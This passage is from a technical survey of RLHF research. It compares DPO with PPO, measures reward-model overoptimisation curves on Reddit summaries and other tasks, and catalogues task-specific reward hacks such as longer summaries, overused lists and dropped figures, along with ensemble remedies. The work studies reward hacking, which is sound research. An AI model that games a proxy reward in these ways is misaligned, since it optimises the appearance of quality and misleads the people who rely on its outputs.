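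The main problem with this account is that model size changes along with the task. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran TL;DR only with the 3-billion-parameter model, and pairwise and pointwise methods differ little with that model on UltraFeedback either. A simpler explanation than an easy task in one case and a hard task in the other is that the two groups perform similarly on any task when the model is small. Results on mathematics support an effect of size. With the same problems and automatically checked answers, the two groups were comparable for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but every pairwise method beat every pointwise one at 14 billion. Testing a much smaller model on TL;DR would help decide between the explanations. If the groups perform similarly on TL;DR because the task is easy, they should differ once the model is small enough for the task to be hard.

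Even on UltraFeedback, the results for the 3-billion-parameter model are mixed. The researchers compared the average of the four pairwise methods with the average of the four pointwise methods, then counted how many of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four gave a difference at least as large. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the actual grouping gave the largest difference on all four measures, for a p-value of 1/70 (0.014) on each. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it did so on two of the four measures, where the pairwise methods led by about 1.5 points.

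The ceiling on TL;DR probably does not entirely hide an effect as large as the one on AlpacaEval 2. For 8-billion-parameter models, the AlpacaEval 2 averages are 27.7% and 22.6%, a gap that corresponds on a log-odds scale to about 2.5 points at a win rate near 91%. The group averages on TL;DR differ by 0.35 points, with a standard error of at most about 0.9. A 2.5-point difference would therefore have been detectable, but none appeared.

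### PPO against DPO, again

Similarly, two later studies reversed the 2023 result for DPO and PPO, and neither used TL;DR. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested both algorithms on dialogue, safety, and programming problems with automatic tests. They also tried iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples new responses from the current policy, labels them with a reward model or by running the code, and trains on the labeled responses.

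| Task and measure | Supervised | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, share of safe replies | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory problems solved in five attempts | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, problems solved with ten submissions | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

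The first two rows show results for 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, and the others for a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. On dialogue, the order is clear but the gaps are moderate. GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and called the rest ties. On CodeContests, DPO's policy produced so much meaningless code that it solved no problems. PPO did not always do best. With a 7-billion-parameter model on APPS, it solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, compared with 30.0% for the supervised model. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, although PPO's replies were much more helpful.

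Xu and colleagues trace DPO's weakness to responses that the data don't cover. Their smallest example has three possible responses and one comparison, in which the first beats the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the second has zero probability, however the rest is split between the first and third, so a policy that gives the third 90% can still minimize the loss. PPO would avoid this, because the reference policy in the example never writes the third response and the KL penalty keeps the trained policy from writing it. The example is somewhat artificial, since the derivation of DPO assumes that the reference policy gives every response some probability. But the researchers saw a milder version of the problem in a small simulation, where DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23.

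In the safety experiments, DPO produced safe replies only 55.4% of the time when it started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions. First fine-tuning that model on safe responses from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both replies were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. The gain from fine-tuning suggests that DPO does better when the starting model already writes the kind of text found in the comparisons. TL;DR comes close to meeting this condition because many of its comparisons involve samples from supervised models trained on the same reference summaries, which may partly explain DPO's strong results there.

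In the same study, PPO's settings mattered much more on programming than on dialogue. With a batch size of 64 and none of the researchers' improvements, PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the supervised model it started from. Rescaling the advantages to a standard range raised this to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised it to 44.4%. On Anthropic's dialogues, all three changes together raised the reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, and even the unimproved PPO beat DPO. A team that tested its PPO code only on dialogue could easily miss settings that make it perform badly on programming.

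*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two algorithms on five preference datasets, using a 13-billion-parameter model and 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher average score on all five datasets. Its overall lead was only 0.7 points, an average of larger differences that partly cancel.

| Kind of benchmark | PPO minus DPO, average over five datasets |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
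| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

The result for truthfulness also depends on the training data. DPO scored 8 points higher than PPO after training on the Nectar dataset, but PPO scored 2.2 points higher after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's overall average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

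Ivison and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. PPO scored 64.9 with a reward model of the same size and 65.8 with a larger one, while DPO scored 64.1. They write in one sentence that DPO was the better method in this case, which contradicts these results.

The 2023 experiment may still be right about its own task. It found a small lead for DPO, using one PPO implementation, one base model and a judge whose prompt could change the winner. The later studies changed the tasks, models, data and PPO settings all at once, so the reversal can't be attributed to the task alone. They do show that the 2023 result doesn't hold for the two algorithms in general.

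### Separating the algorithm from its data

DPO and PPO differ in several ways. One is that PPO is online, training on new responses from the current policy, while DPO is offline, training on a fixed set. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolated this difference by using the same loss, IPO, both online and offline. The online version sampled two responses from the current policy and used a preference model to choose between them. That model was trained on the same comparisons as the offline version, so neither version had extra labels.

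The experiment used TL;DR, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from a public chat platform. An 11-billion-parameter preference model judged the outputs in place of humans. On all four datasets, online training gave a higher win rate than offline training at a given KL divergence, and a higher peak win rate. The TL;DR result therefore carried over to the other three datasets, at least in direction.

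The advantage of online over offline training was larger on TL;DR and helpfulness than on the other two datasets. Tuning may explain part of this difference, because Tang and colleagues took their online settings from earlier work that had tuned them extensively on TL;DR, and did not retune them for the other tasks. They did search over settings for the offline version.

The reason online training wins may also differ between tasks. To test whether it wins simply by seeing more varied responses, the researchers shuffled everything the online run had generated and used it for offline training. This closed little of the gap on most of the datasets, but most of it on the chat-platform data. Results from TL;DR alone would have suggested that online training wins on every task because of the order of the data, with each batch coming from the current policy.

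A comparison by win rate can also miss differences between algorithms. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on summarisation and instruction following. RLHF policies handled unfamiliar kinds of input better than fine-tuned ones, but their outputs were less varied. A judge who sees only one summary per post can't see the loss of variety. That loss may not matter to someone who wants a single summary, but it would matter to someone who wants ten ideas for a story.

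### What an easy task is good for

The reason to run TL;DR anyway is that it catches broken methods with little effort. Rafailov and colleagues tested a simple baseline, unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one without DPO's weighting. It worked well enough on film reviews to include in the plots. On TL;DR, the model trained this way repeated the word "when" dozens of times, and the researchers dropped the baseline. The missing spaces in the open reproduction and ASFT's poor results before its 43-point gain from tuning are similarly obvious failures.

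Detecting a method that has learned nothing takes little data. In the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the supervised model won 35.6% of its comparisons and most tuned methods won about 91%. With 50 posts, the standard error of that difference would be about 8 points, so a method that had learned nothing would score seven standard errors below most tuned methods. Separating APO-Zero's 92.6% from ORPO's 90.2% by two standard errors would take about 1,100 posts if the samples were independent.

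Passing a single-task test is weaker evidence than failing it. PPO with small batches showed no obvious problem on dialogue but lost half the supervised model's ability on programming problems, and a task with 50-token outputs could miss the same fault. The test is most useful at the start of a project, before longer and more varied tasks that require more compute. Running it on thousands more posts would settle which algorithm writes the best Reddit summaries, but it would not change results on other tasks, such as APO-Zero's rank of seventh out of eight on UltraFeedback with the larger model.

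## Measuring overoptimisation on one task

A win rate describes a policy at a single point in its training. To find out whether more optimisation would help or hurt, researchers optimise several policies to different degrees and measure each one. Narrow datasets suit this experiment. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) restricts its analysis to the TL;DR dataset and Pythia models because overoptimisation is hard to measure reliably with larger models, diverse tasks or mixed reward signals.

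Researchers fix a reward model, the proxy, and train several policies against it, each with a different KL penalty $\beta$. Alternatively, they save copies of one policy at intervals during a single run. Each policy answers the same held-out prompts. The researchers score the answers with both the proxy and whatever they treat as the truth, then plot both average scores against the policy's KL divergence. The proxy score normally keeps rising. If the true score rises and then falls, the policies past its peak are overoptimised.

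### A curve judged by people

Stiennon and colleagues ran this experiment on Reddit summaries, with labellers as the source of truth. They optimised policies against an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, and labellers compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's predictions became anti-correlated with human preferences, so policies with higher scores produced worse summaries.

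The most heavily optimised policy reached a KL divergence of about 250. For a summary of about 40 tokens, that makes each token on average about 500 times as probable as under the supervised model. The paper's best policy reached a divergence of 14, which makes each token about 1.4 times as probable. The most heavily optimised policy wrote misspelled rants, nearly all of which ended by begging for help. Readers can tell that such summaries are bad without a careful experiment. Locating the peak in quality is harder, because the policies on either side of it are almost equally good.

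The penalty alone does not determine how far a policy moves, as the paper's list of PPO policies makes clear.

| Reward model | Policy size | Penalty $\beta$ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 1.3B | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| Earlier version | 1.3B | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| Earlier version | 1.3B | 0.05 | 19.0 |
| Final version | 1.3B | 0.05 | 18.0 |
| Final version | 6.7B | 0.05 | 14.0 |

Halving the penalty multiplied the KL divergence by five, and policies trained with the same penalty had divergences between 14 and 19. Researchers therefore have to measure it for every policy.

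The paper has no such curve for the final reward model, so it is unclear where its main policies sit relative to their peak. The final model's training data included 8,293 pairs of summaries sampled from the policies at divergences of 9.4 and 19.0, which may make it more robust to optimisation than the earlier version.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples, which gives a KL divergence of 6.6. Summary quality peaked sooner when they selected summaries by ROUGE, a word-overlap score, than when they used any of three reward models, and labellers liked the ROUGE-selected summaries much less. At the same average reward, labellers found summaries from best-of-n and PPO about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the supervised model.

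Measuring such curves with human judgments takes many comparisons. Estimating a win rate near 50% with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 625 comparisons, so ten policies would take more than 6,000, about a tenth as many as in the paper's training set. Even then, the differences near the peak could be too small to detect.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold reward. OpenAI had built it for InstructGPT, its 2022 project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. They sampled 100,000 pairs of responses from a policy and marked the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored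 its outputs with the gold model.

The prompts were InstructGPT's, which cover a broad range of language tasks. Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that results on WebGPT's question-answering task looked similar, but they do not report them. The best-known measurements of overoptimisation therefore come from a mixture of tasks, and researchers who apply the formulas to Reddit summaries are assuming that they also hold for that single task.

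The main reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so each curve follows one policy as it moves away from its starting point. In a separate test with various penalties, a penalty made the policy stop earlier but did not change its gold score at a given KL divergence. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that their result could be sensitive to training settings, so under other settings a sweep over penalties may give a different curve from a sweep over checkpoints.

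### Finding the peak

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient $\alpha$ determines the early gains, and $\beta$ determines how quickly they fade. (This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty.) The researchers attribute most of $\beta$ to the proxy's mistakes on text unlike its training data.

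The best-of-n formula, chosen using at most 1,000 samples (a KL divergence of about 6), correctly predicted results up to 60,000 samples (a divergence of about 10). The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n,

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

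One of the paper's captions gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ in the second formula, the gain peaks at about 1.36 when $d = e \approx 2.72$, a KL divergence of about 7.4. At a KL divergence of about 55, the policy is back to its initial quality. The location of the peak is very sensitive to $\beta$.

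| $\beta$, with $\alpha = 1$ | KL divergence at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20.1 | 1.79 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 1.17 |

The curve is also quite flat at the top. With $\beta$ at 0.5, stopping at half the best KL divergence loses 5% of the gain, and continuing to twice the best divergence loses 8%. A modest experiment can therefore estimate the peak's height fairly well but its position poorly.

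In this setup, the coefficients changed predictably. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning hardly depended on proxy size. More training data also helped, though less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

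The second formula also gives a reason to collect preferences in rounds, as OpenAI did for its summaries. Suppose $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ with a freshly trained reward model, and the coefficients stay the same. Adding up the gains gives

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

and the peak moves $k$ times further out. In the example above, two rounds would raise the best KL divergence from 7.4 to about 30 and double the gain. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not test it, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

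### The same experiment on Reddit summaries, without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* also uses TL;DR. It tests DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalties and three sizes of Pythia model, for 63 combinations. These algorithms have no separate proxy score to plot, so the experiment tracks only true quality, which GPT-4 judged by comparing the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

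Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, for all three algorithms. With weak penalties, policies usually did best after a quarter of an epoch, then got worse as their KL divergence kept growing. Developers who train for a full epoch and test only the final policy could miss the best one. Correcting the training objective for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so longer summaries cannot fully explain it.

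The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest from the reference policy and began to overoptimise almost immediately. Larger models did better, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In contrast, Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affects the location of the peak, but they kept the proxy fixed when they enlarged the policy. In a direct alignment algorithm, the policy also serves as the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other, and larger proxies were more robust in the earlier experiments too.

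These policies can deteriorate as in Xu and colleagues' example, where DPO's loss allows the policy to produce responses outside the data. Contradictory labels have the same effect. If one labeller prefers summary A, another prefers B, and the reference policy gives the two equal probability, the loss can be at its minimum even when the trained policy almost never writes either. In TL;DR, contradictory labels can affect only the minority of pairs that have more than one label.

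If win rate replaces gold reward, the reinforcement learning formula fits these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fits about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but they are not enough to determine its equation. Each policy's win rate comes from 256 posts, so its standard error is about 3 points near 50%, which limits how precisely any formula can be tested.

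An appendix reports a repeat of the experiment with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogues, using DPO and SLiC. Win rates again rose and then fell. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to Pythia or to summaries, but because the model and the dataset changed together, it can't show how the task affects where win rates peak.

### Best-of-n on a single post

Overoptimisation can occur without policy training. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) sampled 60,000 responses to one TL;DR prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used another Pythia model, trained on TL;DR preferences, to give the responses proxy scores. They set the true reward equal to the proxy score for most responses, but among the highest-scoring responses they made the true reward fall as the proxy score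 rose.

The average true reward of best-of-n rose and then collapsed, as this design guarantees. The experiment is useful for showing how little proxy error is needed to cause the collapse. If the proxy is wrong only about the 5% of responses it scores highest, best-of-n has a 5% chance of picking one of them with one sample, 40% with 10 and 92% with 50. Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true reward falls from 0.95 to 0 across that top 5%. The average true reward is then 0.48 with one sample, peaks at 0.72 with 6 and falls to 0.34 with 50. Measuring accuracy on randomly chosen pairs would barely reveal the error, since about 90% of pairs include no response from the top 5%.

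Khalaf and colleagues reduced overoptimisation by choosing among the samples at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. With the right amount of randomness, this improved the true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n at around 50 samples, even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5%. Finding the right amount requires true scores for a set of responses, which on a real task must come from a better judge.

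The paper also has a theorem that the average true reward can have at most one turning point under best-of-n, whatever the true reward is, but this is too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.001%, and 0 for the rest. The average is then 0.10 with one sample, 0.95 with 50, 0.10 with 10,000 and 1.00 with a million, so it has two turning points. The conclusion does hold if true quality rises and then falls just once as the proxy score increases, which is how the Reddit experiment was built. Whether real reward models behave that way is an empirical question.

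For a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues switched to AlpacaFarm's general instructions. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. In some runs, the gold reward rose to the familiar peak and then fell. When optimising a proxy lowered the gold reward from the start, the best choice was not to optimise at all.

### How much optimisation the data can support

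A larger preference dataset should make a proxy safe to optimise further. Aouad and colleagues try to say by how much. In their theory, the gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. More precisely, if true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

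The square root comes from how slowly the maximum of many random draws grows. The highest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, and best-of-n has a KL divergence $K$ of about $\log n$, so the gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The limit from data arises similarly, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others. The best choice they can support is therefore the best of the relevant responses among those $2M$.

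The returns to data are therefore small. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. The theory also implies that the KL budget should grow in proportion to $\log M$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one adds risk without raising the possible gain. The formula describes the best achievable gain and never falls, although optimising against a particular proxy may lead to a decline.

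To test the dependence on data, the researchers used mixed prompts from a public chat platform, about a third of them on coding. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The researchers found the peak gold reward by trying best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples and by reweighting the samples to approximate an ideal policy. They trained no policies and used no human labels.

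For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different statistically, and it fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. With noiseless labels, the larger proxies gave clearer support for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$. The abstract says the fits explained 97% to 99% of the variation, but with noisy labels they explained only 95% to 96%.

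The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000. The larger datasets were therefore also more varied, and the experiment can't separate the effects of size and variety. On TL;DR, a new post adds less variety than a new request on a chat platform, so the same increase in $M$ could have a different effect. Nobody can calculate the right KL budget for TL;DR from its 92,858 training comparisons, because $p$ and the practical constants are unknown.

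### What carries over to another task

The rise and later fall in quality is the pattern most likely to recur. It appears with human judges on Reddit summaries, with a gold model on mixed instructions, and with direct alignment on summaries and dialogue. *RePO* (2025) also found it on two tests of general assistant answers, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Its training method has no reference policy, but a formula like Gao and colleagues' fitted the results when the average gap in implicit reward replaced KL divergence.

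This pattern has exceptions in both directions. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with checkable answers. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. Accuracy never visibly improved, so any peak must have come before step 15. By the end, on a set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared methods on a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model. Most of them overoptimised, but the paper's own method, which discourages responses unlike those the reward model has seen, kept both proxy and gold reward rising even at KL divergences where policies with an ordinary penalty got worse.

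The coefficients and the position of the peak must be remeasured for each combination of task, reward model and algorithm, partly because KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. A divergence of 7.4 averages about 0.19 per token over a 40-token summary and 0.019 over a 400-token reply. A policy that stays within a KL budget tuned on TL;DR can therefore change its wording far less per token when it writes long answers.

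Comparing published KL values is also risky because they may be on different scales. This is perhaps why the values logged in *Better Call Reward* are all below 0.01. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold reward against recorded KL values, but some of these are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. The paper cautions against reading the recorded values as raw measurements and does not fit a scaling law to them.

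Tracking the proxy reward alone is not enough to detect changes in true quality. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, one of the methods tested held the proxy reward close to a chosen threshold while the gold reward kept changing.

### When the gold reward is wrong

Most of these curves treat a model's score as the truth. Gao and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a best-of-n example whose prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

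| Samples | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model correctly gives the tornado a low score, but it scores the pothole above the sponge. It therefore rates the answer from 30,000 samples above the answer from 10, and few people who know the riddle would agree. One prompt is weak evidence about the average, and the researchers include it partly to show how erratic results on single questions are. But if the gold model often makes the same kind of mistake, the curve will show some overoptimisation as improvement.

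The gold model is most likely to be unreliable far from the starting policy, where it is also scoring text unlike its own training data. If the proxy and gold models share a weakness, a policy can exploit it in both, and the gold score will keep rising. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold reward and what people want, and that reward models may be substantially correlated. Their gold labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike human labels. The choice of gold model can also change the result, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

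Lambert describes an alternative in which researchers split a human preference dataset in half, train a reward model on each half, optimise against the first model and measure the result with the second. Because the second model is trained on human choices, researchers don't have to treat an existing model's scores as the truth. The two models can still share errors, since both learn any bias the labellers have, such as a preference for longer responses.

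A model-based curve is still a low-effort way to choose which policies to have people evaluate. Labellers could compare summaries from the policy at the apparent peak with summaries from one well past it. About 400 comparisons would give a standard error of 2.5 points, so a 55% preference would be two standard errors from an even split. Having people judge the whole curve would take far more comparisons.

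## How reward hacking differs from task to task

An overoptimisation curve shows when quality begins to fall, but not how the policy raises its score, which depends heavily on the task. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies in the same way on three tasks and found different hacks on each. They also tested whether combining several reward models, a popular remedy, would prevent the hacks.

### Three tasks, three kinds of hack

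The researchers ran PPO on three tasks and tracked how the outputs changed. Two of the tasks, TL;DR and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, used reward models trained on human preferences. The third was to write accurate one-sentence summaries of XSum's news articles. Its reward models were trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text supports another, so a summary scored well if the article seemed to support it.

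| Task | What the reward measured | What changed in training |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Human preference between summaries | Summaries doubled in length, and so did the text they shared with the post |
| Helpfulness | Human preference between replies | About half of the replies contained a list, compared with about 8% in the data |
| XSum | Whether the article supports the summary | Summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers |

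Length moved in opposite directions on the two summarisation tasks, so knowing that a task is summarisation is not enough to predict the hack. On TL;DR, a longer summary can cover more of the post, which labellers mildly favour. On XSum, every added detail is another chance for error, so a vague summary is safer than a specific one.

Some of these changes may not be hacks in the strict sense. The researchers found them by inspecting outputs, and did not ask people whether the outputs had become worse. Some users may like lists, and a longer summary may be better up to a point. The evidence on copying is also ambiguous, because the paper describes its measure as a common subsequence in one place and a common substring in another. A subsequence can skip characters, so it would grow with the summary even if the policy copied no more than before. The loss of numbers on XSum is the clearest case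 of a hack, because a news summary is less informative without its figures, even if it is accurate.

### How a slight preference becomes a large shift

These changes are hard to predict from the preference data. Lists make up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies. On TL;DR, preferred summaries average 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2 (Park et al., 2024, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*).

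A weak KL penalty partly explains this. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy reweights the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a small $\beta$ turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. Eisenstein and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 in the dialogue run that produced the lists, which multiplies score differences by 20 before they are exponentiated.

Suppose the reward model adds a bonus $b$ to any reply with a list and is otherwise indifferent to lists. The odds of a list then rise by a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$. Going from 8% to 50% requires a factor of 11.5, so

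$$b = 0.05 \times \log 11.5 \approx 0.12$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.12 corresponds to a 53% preference. If labellers preferred the reply with a list 53% of the time when only one reply had a list, lists would appear in about 8.4% of preferred replies and 7.6% of rejected ones. Both round to 8%, so a bias strong enough to put lists in half of the replies could barely show in the data.

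A similar calculation works for length. Suppose summary lengths are normally distributed with variance $v$, and each extra token adds a small amount $a$ to the score. Preferred summaries will then be about $av$ tokens longer than rejected ones on average, and the best policy's summaries will be $av/\beta$ tokens longer than the reference policy's. With $\Delta$ for the gap in the data,

$$\text{increase in length} \approx \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

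The gap of 2.7 tokens on TL;DR becomes 5 extra tokens with a penalty of 0.5, 27 with 0.1 and 54 with 0.05. These estimates are rough because real lengths have a long upper tail and training may stop short of the best policy. But Park and colleagues tested the same three penalties with DPO and found that weaker penalties gave longer summaries. They report that DPO's answers were about twice as long as those in the data on both TL;DR and Anthropic's dialogues.

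Some biases appear only on new text, so amplification is not the whole explanation. Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward of their DPO policies had little or no correlation with length on the original preference data, but that length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on the policies' own outputs. A reward model can therefore pass a check for length bias on held-out comparisons and still favour length once the policy starts writing longer text.

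### Combining reward models

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and combines the results, on the assumption that different models will make different mistakes. Suppose four models give a bad summary a score of 1 and the fifth wrongly gives it 3, while all five give a better summary 1.2. The bad summary has the higher average, 1.4, but the lower minimum, so an ensemble that uses the lowest score picks the better one. If all five models wrongly give the bad summary 3, no way of combining their scores will help.

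Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models, which came either from the same pretraining run or from different ones. The table shows how often the output picked by best-of-n beat one from the supervised model. The reward models had 3 billion parameters, and each ensemble averaged its members' scores.

| Reward used to pick the output | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
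|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Pretraining the ensemble's five models separately accounts for more than half of the ensemble's gain on TL;DR but less than a third on helpfulness. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the ensemble. When the test was repeated with PaLM 2, which had not seen those comparisons, separate pretraining still had a significant advantage over shared pretraining on TL;DR, but not on helpfulness. Pretraining five models from scratch is expensive, and someone who tested only on TL;DR would probably overestimate how much it helps on dialogue.

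How an ensemble compares with one larger model also depends on the task. On TL;DR, an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining (3.9 billion parameters in total) won 85.0% of the time, about the same as one 3-billion-parameter model. On helpfulness, the ensemble won 79.2% of the time, slightly more than the single model's 77.9%.

On XSum, ensembles brought only small gains in reinforcement learning, and the type of ensemble hardly mattered. One suggested explanation is that all the models rewarded the same simple strategy of writing short summaries, leaving few individual mistakes for the ensemble to cancel out.

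Ensembles stopped none of the hacks in the earlier table. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained against the TL;DR ensemble. The policy trained against the helpfulness ensemble used lists in about half of its replies, as did the policies trained against three of the ensemble's five members. Win rates alone would not reveal this, because policies trained against an ensemble wrote better outputs on average than those trained against a single reward model. With small reward models and a weak KL penalty, policies overoptimised on TL;DR even when the ensemble's members had different pretraining.

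Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion from a single instruction-following dataset, AlpacaFarm. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward, and in some experiments flipped 25% of the labels. They trained ensembles of five small proxies, all from the same pretrained model, and combined their scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

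With best-of-n sampling, taking the minimum score from several reward models or penalising variance between their scores led to no overoptimisation at up to 12,500 samples, while averaging the scores led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced final quality.

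These results are good evidence that ensembles can correct mistakes that vary between models. They are weaker evidence about hacks that come from human labels, because the gold reward supplied both the labels and the final scores. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and looked for specific behaviours, so they could find faults that every reward model shared.

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) reduces the compute needed to combine reward models by averaging their weights, which leaves a single model to run. Averaging works because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to stay compatible, so the method can't combine models from different pretraining runs, even though that kind of diversity helped most on TL;DR.

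Ramé and colleagues tested weight averaging on summarisation with best-of-n and reinforcement learning. A policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of its comparisons with a policy trained with a single reward model. That is a large improvement, but Eisenstein and colleagues compared their policies with a supervised model, so the two papers' win rates can't be compared. The result on summaries also doesn't show whether weight averaging would prevent a fault such as the overuse of lists in dialogue.

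### Length, dataset by dataset

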